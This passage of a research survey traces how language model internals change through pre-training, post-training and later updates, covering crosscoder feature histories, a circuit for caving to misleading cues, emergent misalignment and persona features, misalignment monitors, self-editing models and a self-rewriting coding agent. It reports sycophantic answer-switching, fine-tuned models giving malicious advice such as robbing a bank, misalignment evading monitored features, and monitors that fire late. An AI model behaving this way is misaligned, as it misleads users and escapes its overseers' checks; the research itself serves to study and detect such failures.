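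The table lists some of the features found in Pythia-1B and each feature's share of influence after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens of training.

| Feature | Most active on | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4897 | Words ending in "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| 10523 | Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| 11274 | Compound nouns, especially in scientific writing | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
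| 14623 | Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 3852 | "man", including in words such as "manned" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |

The general trend was from features for particular word endings towards features for grammatical classes. It continued after 4 billion tokens, although accuracy changed little from then on.

Feature 3852 doesn't follow this trend. It mattered for agreement at 1 billion tokens, had almost no influence at 4 billion, and mattered again at the end. A researcher who compared only the first and last checkpoints would probably conclude that the model had used it throughout. A feature for "woman" showed the same pattern more weakly, with shares of 0.55, 0.10 and 0.34. Bayazit and colleagues found few features of this kind, and most were hard to interpret.

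The shares of feature 3852 leave a lot open:

- Effects of 1.57, 0.04 and 1.39 would produce these shares, and so would effects a hundred times smaller. The shares show how a feature's influence is divided between checkpoints but not how large it is.
- RelIE ignores the sign of an effect. The feature could have helped the model choose the right verb at 1 billion tokens and hindered it at 286 billion.
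- More than 98 per cent of training lies between the second and third checkpoints. The feature could have regained its influence at any time in that interval, or lost and regained it repeatedly.
- A low share doesn't mean that the feature was absent. At 4 billion tokens the model may still have represented "man" but relied on other features, perhaps the one for plural nouns such as "students", to choose the verb.

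OLMo-1B gives the clearest evidence that a model can keep changing internally while its performance stays steady. Its accuracy mostly levelled off after 33 billion tokens, but its middle-layer activations kept changing until the last checkpoint, at about 3 trillion. A feature for plural nouns that describe people's jobs or attributes was equally influential at both points, while one for plural countable objects had 71 per cent of its influence at the last checkpoint. Several other late features responded to line breaks, so the later changes did not simply refine the model's grammar.

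In BLOOM-1B, some early features worked in only one language, such as a detector for the main verb in English. Later in training, the model relied more on features that worked in several languages. English, French, Spanish and Portuguese shared more of their ten most influential agreement features after 341 billion tokens than after 55 billion, although performance was similar. Sharing could be more efficient, since one feature can replace several, but the researchers did not measure whether it freed any capacity. Hindi shared far fewer features with the other languages, and most of those were for punctuation.

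### Thirty-two checkpoints at once

Comparing only three checkpoints leaves out most of a feature's history. Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders with up to 98,304 features on 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. Most features fell into two groups. Some existed in the untrained network, suddenly weakened and recovered around step 128, and then gradually faded. Others began to form around step 1,000 and reached full strength at various later times.

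Before step 1,000, the models mainly learned how common each token is and which tokens tend to follow which. Their loss approached the lowest value possible from these statistics alone, which may explain how it could fall so fast before most of the lasting features had formed.

The later features were durable. Most had a decoder norm above 0.3 in more than 60 per cent of the checkpoints. This figure is hard to convert into a length of time because the checkpoints are unevenly spaced, with 20 of the 32 coming before step 10,000. A feature that formed at step 1,000 and lasted to the end would be present in 21 checkpoints, or 66 per cent. One that formed just after step 10,000 and also lasted to the end would be present in at most 12, or 38 per cent, even though it had existed for more than nine-tenths of training.

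More complex features tended to peak later. Ge and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, rate the complexity of 100 features from 1 (a single word) to 5 (a theme that unites varied contexts). The ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with the time of the peak, so complexity accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in timing. Rule-based searches in Pythia-6.9B found a clearer sequence, in which features that respond to the previous token mostly arose between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and features for repeated sequences mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

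Researchers disagree about how suddenly features form. Xu and colleagues describe a mostly gradual process, Ge and colleagues found both gradual and abrupt cases, and *The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) reports clear thresholds in training time and model size. Part of the disagreement may come from measurement. After step 1,000, Pythia's published checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so any change completed between two checkpoints looks like a jump. A smooth rise can also look like a threshold if researchers count a feature only after it passes a fixed score.

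Ge and colleagues found the same kind of turnover among features for verb agreement that other researchers had found among attention heads. In sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", features for plural nouns came first. Three features that mark phrases such as "near the desk", or the point where they end, then each became the largest contributor at different points. Ablating a few tens of features was enough to disrupt the task at any checkpoint, and keeping only a few tens was enough to restore it. This is good evidence that the crosscoder had found parts the model used, at least for simple tasks.

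Neuroscientists have seen something similar in animals, where the neural activity associated with a behaviour changes while the behaviour stays stable. They call this representational drift. In 2017, Laura Driscoll, Christopher Harvey and colleagues reported that in mice trained to navigate a virtual maze, many neurons in the posterior parietal cortex gained or lost their link to particular parts of the task over several weeks, while the mice kept performing it well. Neuroscientists can record only some of an animal's neurons and must infer how the connections between them have changed, whereas a researcher with two checkpoints can read every weight. The causes may also differ, because an animal's brain keeps changing after it has learned a task, while a network's weights stay fixed unless someone trains it further.

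### Shared features that look unique

The price on active features, which makes the decoder norm informative, can also distort it. Take a feature that should contribute 4 at one checkpoint and 0.8 at another. For a contribution a and a reconstructed value r, the cost at each checkpoint is

(a − r)² + λr

With λ = 2, the cost is lowest at r = a − 1, or at r = 0 if a is less than 1. The crosscoder therefore records 3 at the first checkpoint and 0 at the second. The relative decoder norm should be 0.8 / 4.8, or 0.17, but is 0, so a shared feature looks unique to the first checkpoint.

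Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) described such false reports of unique features, and a way to reduce them, in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. Their alternative, the BatchTopK crosscoder, does not penalise activation strength. It keeps the strongest activations across a batch of text and sets the rest to zero, so a feature that stays active can keep a weak contribution in one of the models.

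Ge and colleagues used a different penalty, which levels off for strong contributions. The penalty is 0.995 for a contribution of 3 and 1 for a contribution of 30, so it does little to shrink strong features. But for a contribution of 0.1 it is 0.0997, almost the same as a linear penalty, so weak features could still disappear.

Bayazit and colleagues used the ordinary linear sparsity penalty, so some of the zero effects they report may be artefacts. If the crosscoder has removed a feature's direction at one checkpoint, the estimated effect there is zero even if the model uses the feature there. Their ablation test can't detect this error because it removes features from the same dictionary. The compound-noun feature with shares of 0.00, 1.00 and 0.00 may have existed only around 4 billion tokens into training, but a BatchTopK crosscoder would test this better.

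Crosscoders can also split one feature into two. Ge and colleagues saw this occasionally among very active features, where two entries had similar meanings and directions but responded to slightly different text. If one entry mainly covered the early checkpoints and the other the late ones, an observer would see one feature vanish and another emerge, even though the network had only modified one feature.

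They also checked whether the decoder norm reflects anything in the model, by training probes to predict from each checkpoint's activations when a feature would be active. The average correlation between the norm and the probes' error was −0.87, so the norm was generally higher where the probes predicted the feature more accurately. But the probes learned from the crosscoder's own record of when each feature was active, so they would not have shown if the crosscoder had split a feature or combined two.

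### Random seeds and early checkpoints

Training one crosscoder on all the checkpoints removes the effect of random seeds on matching, but the seed still affects which features the dictionary contains. Feature 3852 comes from one dictionary and might not appear in another. Bayazit and colleagues trained crosscoders with three seeds and found that all of them reconstructed the activations consistently, but two dictionaries can do that with different entries. A safety team would need to find the same history in dictionaries trained with other seeds before relying on the history of a single feature.

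Broad patterns are more stable. He and colleagues fitted crosscoders directly to weights, using the matrix at the end of the model that turns activations into a score for each token. In 20 of their 21 dictionaries for Pythia models, the fastest reorganisation of this matrix appeared between steps 512 and 1,600, and in the other it appeared in the adjacent period. The mix of feature types was far less stable. In the main dictionary for Pythia-1B, 24 per cent of features peaked early and then decayed. In one fitted without the checkpoints before step 256, 0.02 per cent did.

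Very early checkpoints are also difficult because sparse autoencoders work poorly on random networks. Bayazit and colleagues found features from early checkpoints generally harder to interpret, but their main quality check does not reveal this problem. When they replaced Pythia-1B's middle-layer activations with the crosscoder's reconstructions, the loss rose by only 0.03 at 1 billion tokens, compared with 0.16 at 4 billion and 0.54 at 286 billion. The early increase is small because the early model already predicts badly, so damage to its activations has little effect on its loss. The late increase is more serious because it corresponds to a fall of about 42 per cent in the typical probability of the correct token, so the dictionary misses a good deal of what the finished model uses.

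An early feature can also have a small effect because the last step of the model has not yet learned to use it. He and colleagues found that at step 512, a probe on Pythia-6.9B's final activations could tell almost perfectly whether a subject was singular or plural, while the model's own choice of verb was still at chance. Pythia-1B had a similar early gap, and its checkpoint at 1 billion tokens comes from about step 500. A low share at that checkpoint, such as the 0.02 for plural nouns like "students", may therefore reflect the model's output weights more than whether the feature had formed.

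## What fine-tuning and reinforcement learning rearrange

A language model can represent information before it uses that information in its outputs, as Pythia-6.9B did with singular and plural subjects early in training. The same may happen on a larger scale in post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that turn a base model into an assistant. An assistant that behaves very differently from its base model may have new mechanisms, or it may use the old ones at different times and strengths. If training only suppresses a mechanism, later training or an unusual prompt could bring it back.

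Early studies of fine-tuning mostly found mechanisms that the model already had. In 2024, Jain and colleagues described fine-tuning as a thin wrapper over abilities that the model kept. Prakash and colleagues found that it strengthened an existing circuit for entity tracking, which means keeping track of facts about several things in a text, such as which box holds the apple. Lee and colleagues found that preference training meant to make a model less toxic left the model's ability to produce toxic text in place but bypassed it.

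### A circuit for following hints

In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) followed one mechanism through several stages of post-training. A model may correctly answer C to a multiple-choice question, then switch to B when the user adds "I think the answer is B". Gupta and colleagues call this caving. They tested four kinds of misleading cue: a user's suggestion, a fake earlier answer attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about a wrong option, and an earlier example that gives the same question a wrong label.

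To find the responsible attention heads, the researchers replaced a head's output at the last token with its output on the same prompt without the cue, and checked whether the right answer returned. In three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, replacing the outputs of eight heads together reversed 69 to 92 per cent of the switches across the four cue types. Doing the same with random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8 per cent. In a 14-billion-weight model, the effect was spread over more heads.

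The researchers put the base model's query and output weights back into those heads. The query weights help determine where a head attends, and the output weights determine what it adds to the residual stream. If post-training had built this circuit, the swap should have reduced caving, but caving barely changed. The test rules out only those weights as the source of the difference, because the heads still receive their inputs from the post-trained model's other layers.

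Most of the base models cave readily when given the question as plain text. In chat format, where special markers separate the user's turns from the assistant's, four of the six base models rarely answer correctly, so they have few right answers to abandon. Comparing the base and post-trained versions in chat format therefore makes it look as if post-training causes caving. In plain text, which both versions can handle, post-training significantly reduced caving in four of the six models.

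A small amount of training makes a base model cave more often in chat format. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama-3.1-8B base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples with no misleading cues, and it then caved at least as often as a model trained on 939,000 examples. Without any fine-tuning, placing eight ordinary dialogue turns before the question raised the base model's caving rate from 22 to 69 per cent, on questions chosen because a post-trained model caves on them. Whatever produced the caving in that experiment was therefore already in the base model.

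#### What the last stage changed

The researchers then studied Tulu-3 and OLMo-2, two model families with published checkpoints from each stage of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning comes first and trains the model to imitate example answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains it to favour the better of two answers. Reinforcement learning comes last and rewards answers that can be verified as correct. In 12 of 13 comparisons, a misleading cue raised the probability of the wrong option more after reinforcement learning than before it, and 11 of those 12 increases were statistically significant.

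To see what had changed, Gupta and colleagues ran each checkpoint with the other's attention patterns in six middle layers and left everything else alone. They measured the fraction of the difference that the swap moved:

M = (effect after the swap − own effect) / (other checkpoint's effect − own effect)

If a cue raises the wrong option's probability by 0.30 in one checkpoint and 0.40 in the other, and the swap changes the first checkpoint's increase to 0.37, then M is 0.7. For suggested answers, measured M was between 0.61 and 0.73 in both families and in both directions.

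In Tulu-3, some random control sets of six layers moved the difference just as much, so the result failed a rule that the researchers had set in advance. Those sets included layer 17, which contains an important head from the circuit. In a second round, the researchers excluded all the layers already implicated, and each of 20 new random sets per family moved less than 0.3 of the difference. This fix is reasonable, but they devised it after seeing the first failure.

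The six layers lie just below the heads that attend most strongly to the letter of the suggested option. When Gupta and colleagues scaled attention to the cue in those heads alone, Tulu-3's behaviour did not move towards the other checkpoint's, and OLMo-2's moved less than halfway. Reinforcement learning therefore appears to have changed how strongly the model uses the circuit largely through attention in earlier layers, which an observer who inspected only the known heads would have missed.

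Reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily make models more susceptible to cues. Meta's assistant, built from the same Llama base as Tulu-3, is considerably less susceptible than the final Tulu-3 model. The 70-billion-weight Tulu-3 showed no increase in susceptibility, although its last training stage changed its weights only 1/45 as much as the smaller model's. The circuit plays only a modest part when models write free-form answers, so the evidence that they rely on old machinery is strong mainly for multiple-choice questions.

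### How much of a circuit survives

Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning may also differ in how much of a model's original arrangement they disturb. Researchers already had behavioural evidence that models forget fewer earlier skills under reinforcement learning than under supervised fine-tuning. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) looked for a corresponding difference inside Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which they trained to answer science questions.

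They identified circuits by learning a mask, a number between 0 and 1 for every attention head. At 0 the head keeps its normal activation, and at 1 it takes the activation from an altered prompt, for example one with the answer options swapped. The training procedure looks for a mask that makes the model give the altered prompt's answer, with a penalty for every head it uses:

loss = −log P(target answer) + λ · (sum of the mask values)

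The penalty pushes most unnecessary heads towards 0, and the heads left near 1 form the circuit. Retention is the share of the original model's circuit that also appears in the circuit found after training.

| | Original | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads in the circuit | 297 | about 265 | about 296 |
| Share of all heads | 51.6% | 46.0% | 51.4% |
| Original circuit's heads retained | – | about 52% | about 68% |

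Among the models that had learned the new task best, reinforcement learning retained 15.8 percentage points more of the original circuit than fine-tuning did. The two methods were similar at low levels of new-task performance. Reinforcement learning also learned the science questions more slowly.

The raw percentages overstate how faithful the supervised model was to the original. Its 52 per cent is only about 6 points above the 46.0 per cent expected from a random set of heads the same size as its circuit. The reinforcement-learning model's 68 per cent is about 17 points above its own chance level of 51.4 per cent. Circuit size therefore accounts for roughly 5 of the 16 points between the two models. Rojas Nunez and colleagues also do not report repeating the mask search on an unchanged model, which would have shown how much two searches disagree when nothing has been rearranged.

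Neither method seemed to target the heads that mattered most. The researchers measured how necessary each head was by how much disrupting it lowered the probability of the right answer, then compared this with the change in its mask value. The correlation was −0.125 for supervised fine-tuning and 0.022 for reinforcement learning, neither clearly different from zero. But because the comparison used signed changes, increases in some important heads would have cancelled out decreases in others, so the test can't rule out large changes to important heads in both directions.

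The reinforcement-learning model kept more of the circuit and more of its earlier skills, but its output probabilities moved further from the original model's. If this holds elsewhere, developers can't judge how much a model has changed inside by how much its outputs have changed.

The study is weak evidence for a general rule. It covers one small model, and its circuits were for science questions, while the forgetting appeared on other tests, such as common-sense reasoning. The paper is also inconsistent about where reinforcement learning started. Its method section describes reinforcement learning as continuing from the supervised model, but its training curves show both methods starting from the original model. If reinforcement learning started from the supervised model, it would have restored heads that supervised fine-tuning had displaced, whereas from the original model it would have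 displaced fewer heads than supervised fine-tuning did.

### Emergent misalignment

In those experiments, training changed how a model answered particular kinds of question. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported a much broader change after fine-tuning GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

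Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. A version of GPT-4o trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Models trained on correct advice did not become misaligned.

Fine-tuning on bad advice did more than remove the model's safety training. Wang and colleagues gave the same bad advice to a version of GPT-4o that had never been safety-trained to refuse harmful requests. Before the fine-tuning, this version misbehaved only in a few narrow areas. Afterwards, it was about as broadly misaligned as the safety-trained model that had received the same fine-tuning.

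#### Finding and steering the persona features

To find out what had changed, Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's middle layer, using text from the model's original training. They ran GPT-4o on the test questions before and after the bad fine-tuning and ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen. Then they steered the model with the top 1,000, which means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations at every token:

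new activation = old activation + s · (feature direction)

A positive s strengthens the feature and a negative s suppresses it. The researchers limited s so that no more than 10 per cent of answers became incoherent, because a large enough push in any direction makes a model produce nonsense.

Of the ten features that stood out, the strongest responded in ordinary text to quotations from morally dubious characters. Wang and colleagues named it the toxic persona. Several others responded to sarcasm, including long passages of sarcastic bad advice. Steering the original GPT-4o towards the toxic persona produced misaligned answers without fine-tuning, and steering the fine-tuned models away from it suppressed their misalignment. The change in this feature's activation also separated every misaligned model in the main comparison from every aligned one.

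Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned many kinds of character from its original training text, including villains. In their account, fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a villain, since that is one way to make such advice more probable, and this also brings out the rest of the villain's behaviour. The steering results support this, because the toxic-persona direction could already change the original model's behaviour. However, the method would tend to find old features even if new ones had also formed, because a dictionary trained on the original text may have no entry for a feature that fine-tuning created.

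Reinforcement learning produced the same effect in o3-mini, a reasoning model, when the researchers rewarded bad answers. A reward carries far less information than thousands of written examples, which makes it more likely that the training drew on something the model already had. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes described itself as having a "bad boy" persona.

#### More than one route

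Misalignment can arise through features other than the toxic persona. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) penalises a chosen set of misalignment features during fine-tuning. This worked well for one pass through the data, but the misalignment returned with longer training. The evidence suggested that it returned through other directions in the same layer, which the chosen features did not cover. A team that monitored only the original features could have seen them stay inactive and wrongly concluded that the method was still working.

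The misalignment direction also depends on the training data. Soligo, Turner and colleagues found in 2025 that models misaligned by different datasets had very similar directions, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) revisited this in two models with 32 billion weights, using other kinds of dataset. In one test, ablating a model's own misalignment direction reduced its misalignment, but ablating the direction found in a model trained on insecure code increased it, although both models had started from the same base. Wang and colleagues had already seen signs of such variety when obviously bad advice activated features for sarcasm and subtly bad advice activated one for understatement.

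The behaviour is easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a misaligned GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code, and its misalignment score fell to 0.1 per cent. Fine-tuning on good health advice instead lowered the score to 0.5 per cent, but that model remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Unrelated good examples seem to suppress the general misbehaviour without removing the tendency to write insecure code, much as in Lee and colleagues' account of toxicity.

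### Whether the internals move first

A persona feature would be most useful to a safety team if it became more active before the model's behaviour changed. Wang and colleagues found something like this when they trained models on mixtures of good and bad examples. With 5 per cent bad data, the toxic persona feature was already clearly more active, although the misalignment score was still zero. Misaligned answers appeared only when the share of bad data reached 25 per cent for health advice and 75 per cent for code. The feature is therefore more sensitive than the test questions, but each mixture was a separate, finished training run, so the result doesn't show that the feature changes before behaviour does within a run.

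In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tracked four models with 7 to 9 billion weights during fine-tuning. In each model's activations, they found seven directions for traits such as honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. They calculated the honesty direction, for instance, by subtracting the average activation under instructions to be dishonest from the average under instructions to be honest. Every ten training steps, they measured how far the model's activations on 115 neutral prompts had moved along each direction. A statistical model used the seven measurements to predict the rate of misaligned answers, and the monitor raised an alarm when the predicted rate passed 6 per cent.

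On datasets it had not seen, the monitor missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 5 of 251 safe ones. A similar monitor based on the training loss missed 47 per cent of the dangerous ones. The amount of internal movement alone was not enough to identify misalignment. When Nghiem and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on harmless sports advice, its internal state moved 72 per cent as far as it did on dangerous sports advice, yet the model did not become misaligned. The pattern of movement across the seven traits distinguished the two cases.

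In 24 runs that became dangerous, the monitor raised the alarm before the behaviour crossed the threshold in 4, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in 4, which is disappointing for a warning system. The result is also weaker evidence about the timing of internal changes than it looks, because Nghiem and colleagues fitted the monitor to predict the current rate of misalignment. A perfect monitor of that kind would go off exactly when the behaviour crossed the threshold, even if some other internal change had come much earlier.

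The monitor also has to be calibrated to its model. It missed every dangerous checkpoint when it was transferred without adjustment to a 14-billion-weight Qwen model, and 16 per cent of them after recalibration. It failed on models that were already misaligned when training began.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that models from four families learned, on average, 93 per cent of the insecure-code task before emergent misalignment appeared. Stopping training early would have avoided the misalignment in five of the seven runs that developed it, while keeping at least 90 per cent of the task performance. The tests measured behaviour, so the toxic persona could have been growing undetected while the models learned the task, or it could have formed later.

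#### A sharp turn in a very small adapter

Turner, Soligo and colleagues looked for the moment of change in what they call model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to show a problem so that researchers can study it. In the simplest case, they froze a model's weights and added a rank-1 adapter, which changes one weight matrix W in the smallest possible way:

output = Wx + s · (a · x) · b

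The number a · x measures how well the input x matches the list a, and the adapter adds the direction b multiplied by that number. Training can change only a and b, so everything the model learns has to fit into one detector (a) and one direction (b). An adapter this small was still enough to produce emergent misalignment.

The adapter has so few numbers that a change of direction during training is easy to see. At each step, the researchers calculate the cosine between the line back to where the adapter was a few steps earlier and the line forward to where it will be a few steps later. The cosine is −1 if the path is straight and +1 if it doubles back. A path from (0, 0) to (1, 0) to (1, 1) makes a right-angled turn, so its cosine is 0. Turner and colleagues reported a sharp transition of this kind between the aligned and misaligned phases.

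Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tried to reproduce the link in Qwen2.5-14B with risky financial advice. They saw a spike around step 200 but no matching change in behaviour, and no such spike in later rounds of training. Their comparison is shaky because the spike came from a run with a single rank-1 adapter, while the misalignment rate came from a run with much larger adapters throughout the model. The two runs need not have changed at the same time.

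Rao and colleagues' other, more useful finding is that a difference in answer length had looked like a lasting change in the model. After training on good financial advice, the model seemed to resist further training on bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, bad advice misaligned the model again.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

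All of this research on emergent misalignment began with a known behaviour. Minder, Dumas and co-workers asked whether someone could work out what a model had been fine-tuned on without seeing the data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes a method simple enough to state in one line:

trace = average activation after fine-tuning − average activation before

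Researchers compared a fine-tuned model's middle-layer activations with the original model's on 10,000 ordinary web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning. They averaged the differences separately for each of the first five tokens. They then translated the average differences into words, and also added a magnified copy of them to the fine-tuned model's activations. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks", "options" and "investments". With the magnified differences added, the model answered a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with a pitch for high-growth shares.

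The researchers gave such results to an AI agent and asked it what the fine-tuning was for. The agent could ask the models five questions, and it named at least the broad purpose for 91 per cent of 33 models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Agents without the traces could ask 50 questions and did so for only 39 per cent. This is impressive for legibility, because the observer learns roughly what changed without a dictionary of features or a list of suspected behaviours.

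But the traces probably come from overfitting. If every training example concerns finance, a model can lower its loss by favouring finance all the time, even on a web page about gardening. When Minder and colleagues removed this bias, the models did worse on the fine-tuning data, and two of the three models tested did better on ordinary text. Mixing in one unrelated text for every ten training texts already weakened the traces substantially. In one small Llama model they fell to the baseline level, although that model also learned less of what it was meant to learn.

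Ordinary chat tuning, which covers many subjects, left few traces or none. Six of the 33 models were emergent-misalignment model organisms like those Turner and colleagues built, so the clear internal signals in that research may be due in good part to the narrow training. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with their persona features. They studied a behaviour they already knew about by comparing models before and after a short, narrow round of fine-tuning, and they expect that longer and broader post-training may need other tools, such as crosscoders.

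## Systems that keep changing after release

Training often continues after a model's release, so what researchers knew about its internals may become outdated. A system in use can change in three ways. Its developer can train the weights further and release a new version. The system can update its weights or a stored memory while it runs. An agent, which is a program that lets a model act through software tools, can also rewrite its own code, prompts or notes without changing the model's weights.

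Developers routinely release new versions of their models. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, describes deployed models as rarely static because developers compress them, fine-tune them and attach adapters. Commercial assistants such as ChatGPT can also save notes about a user and read them in later conversations. Systems that make lasting changes to their weights while running, and agents that rewrite their own code, are still found mostly in research.

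### More training on new facts

Continual pre-training means resuming a model's original next-token training on new text, usually to update its facts. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026) trained three models this way for ten epochs on recent versions of 9,171 Wikipedia pages connected with 100 people and places. They used adapters that changed only some of the attention weights, and questioned the models about each person or place after every epoch.

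In Llama 3.2 1B, a model with a billion weights, the loss fell throughout. The model's average recall of the facts rose from 30 to 40 per cent by epoch 4 and was still 40 per cent at epochs 6, 8 and 10, but the people and places it knew kept changing. If a person or place counts as known when recall is at least 60 per cent, the model forgot five or six in each of those four epochs. Its accuracy on unrelated multiple-choice questions fell from 50 to 26 per cent, about what guessing would give.

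The researchers extracted a circuit from this model at every epoch to see what had changed inside. They used one sentence, "The name of the current head of state of … is", with 16 countries. They used a gradient-based method to estimate how much each internal connection contributed to the answer, and the 50,000 strongest connections formed the circuit. They compared circuits by Jaccard similarity, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. If training replaced half of the original 50,000, the circuits would share 25,000 out of 75,000 connections, a similarity of 0.33.

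The circuit became much less similar to the original in the first epoch, when training replaced many of its connections (most of them, according to one description in the paper), and the similarity kept falling. Mousavi and colleagues then took the circuits from before training, from epoch 7 and from the end, and measured throughout training how often each put the right name among its top ten predictions. The scores rose and fell from epoch to epoch. The epoch-7 circuit scored highest at epoch 7, when the whole model's recall also peaked, and then declined.

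Mousavi and colleagues conclude that training keeps overwriting the routes by which the model recalls facts. But in their own results, the circuit from the original model scored best in the last epochs, when it should have been the most thoroughly overwritten. The model may have had several overlapping routes to the answer, so that older routes still worked even though the list of the 50,000 strongest connections changed a good deal.

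The evidence is also narrow. If the researchers scored the circuits on the same 16 countries, a single changed answer would move the score by about six percentage points. The scores did not vary across five runs, but the researchers appear to have repeated only the circuit extraction, not the training. Another training run might rearrange the circuit differently.

### Models that write their own weight updates

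Test-time training temporarily adapts a model's weights to the input it has just received, such as the worked examples in a puzzle. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) built on this idea to make lasting changes. In the paper's method, SEAL, a model writes a self-edit, which is training material or a set of training settings for its own next update. For a Wikipedia passage, the self-edit is a list of statements that follow from it.

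SEAL has an inner loop that updates the weights and an outer loop that improves the self-edits:

1. The model reads a passage and writes five alternative self-edits.
2. For each one, the training program fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on it.
3. Each copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it again.
4. The program keeps the self-edit that led to the best answers, and trains the original model to write more like it.

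One round covered 50 passages. With three repetitions of every update, it required 750 small fine-tuning runs and took about six hours on two graphics processors. The table compares the percentage of questions that Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly after two rounds with the percentages after simpler ways of updating it.

| Training material | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
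| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and self-edits, before the outer loop | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and statements written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and self-edits, after the outer loop | 47.0 | 43.8 |

The outer loop raised the score, but changing the prompt could raise it as much. When the researchers asked the untrained model for a longer list of statements, the single-passage score was 49.3 per cent. Asking it to rewrite the passage in several ways gave 49.4 per cent, and two rounds of the outer loop then raised that to 55.6 per cent.

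In a second test, the self-edits specified settings such as the learning rate and whether to add rotated copies of the examples. On eight visual puzzles, 72.5 per cent of the self-edits led to a correct answer, compared with 20 per cent before the outer loop. Zweiger and colleagues had selected puzzles that their small model could solve with well-chosen settings, so the result shows that SEAL can learn to choose settings but gives little evidence of how well it would do on puzzles in general.

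The updates also interfered with one another. As the model absorbed a series of passages, with a new self-edit for each, its answers about earlier ones gradually got worse but did not collapse. Zweiger and colleagues had not trained it to retain what it had absorbed.

Anyone can read a self-edit before the update happens, but it is hard to predict what it will do to the weights. Although the passage contains the answers to the questions, training on it alone raised accuracy by less than one percentage point, while training on it together with the model's own restatements raised accuracy by 14 points. An update can also have effects far outside its subject. Training GPT-4o on insecure code made it broadly misaligned, which a reviewer could have missed even after reading every training example.

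Self-edits could also become harder to review. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) defines a self-edit as any executable procedure by which a system modifies itself, which could include arbitrary code. In practice, both that paper and SEAL limit self-edits to data and settings, which a fixed training procedure applies.

A system can avoid weight updates by storing new information as text and retrieving it when needed. Mousavi and colleagues tried this with their Wikipedia pages. For the less common people and places, the best continually trained version of Llama 3.2 1B recalled 33 per cent of the facts. The original model recalled 44 per cent when it could search all the pages, and 58 per cent when it received the right one. People can read, correct or delete the stored text, which makes oversight easier, but they still can't see directly how the model uses it in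 its computation.

### An agent that edits its own code

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) let an agent rewrite the program around a model without changing the model's weights. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are impractical, so the Darwin version tests each change on programming tasks. It started with one simple agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files.

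The system keeps an archive of agents and repeatedly selects one as a parent. Agents with high scores are more likely to be selected and those with many descendants are less likely, but every agent has some chance. The selected agent examines logs of its attempts at the tasks, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The system then tests the new agent on ten tasks, and on more if it does well. The new agent enters the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

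After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a test that uses real faults in Python projects. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The best Polyglot agent had scored 38 per cent on the 50 tasks used during the search, so part of its apparent improvement did not carry over to the full benchmark. The SWE-bench scores also come from tasks used in the search and may be somewhat inflated for the same reason.

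Because the archive records every agent's parent and code, Zhang and colleagues could trace each edit between the first agent and the best one. The edits are easy to understand. One let the agent view selected lines instead of a whole file, and another let it replace specific text. Later edits made it attempt a task several times, take its earlier attempts into account and have a model choose the best solution. At rounds 4 and 56, edits leading to the best agent lowered the score, so a search that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

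Zhang and colleagues report no harmful or malicious behaviour in the agents, but they warn that rewarding only benchmark scores could introduce vulnerabilities, and that repeated edits could make the code too complicated for people to follow.

A reader of the agent's code can see how it uses the model's answers, but can't predict from the code alone how much an edit will help, because that also depends on the model. When the researchers ran the same finished agent with other models, it solved 59.5 per cent of the tasks with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 19 per cent for the original agent. With o3-mini, it solved 33 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for the original.

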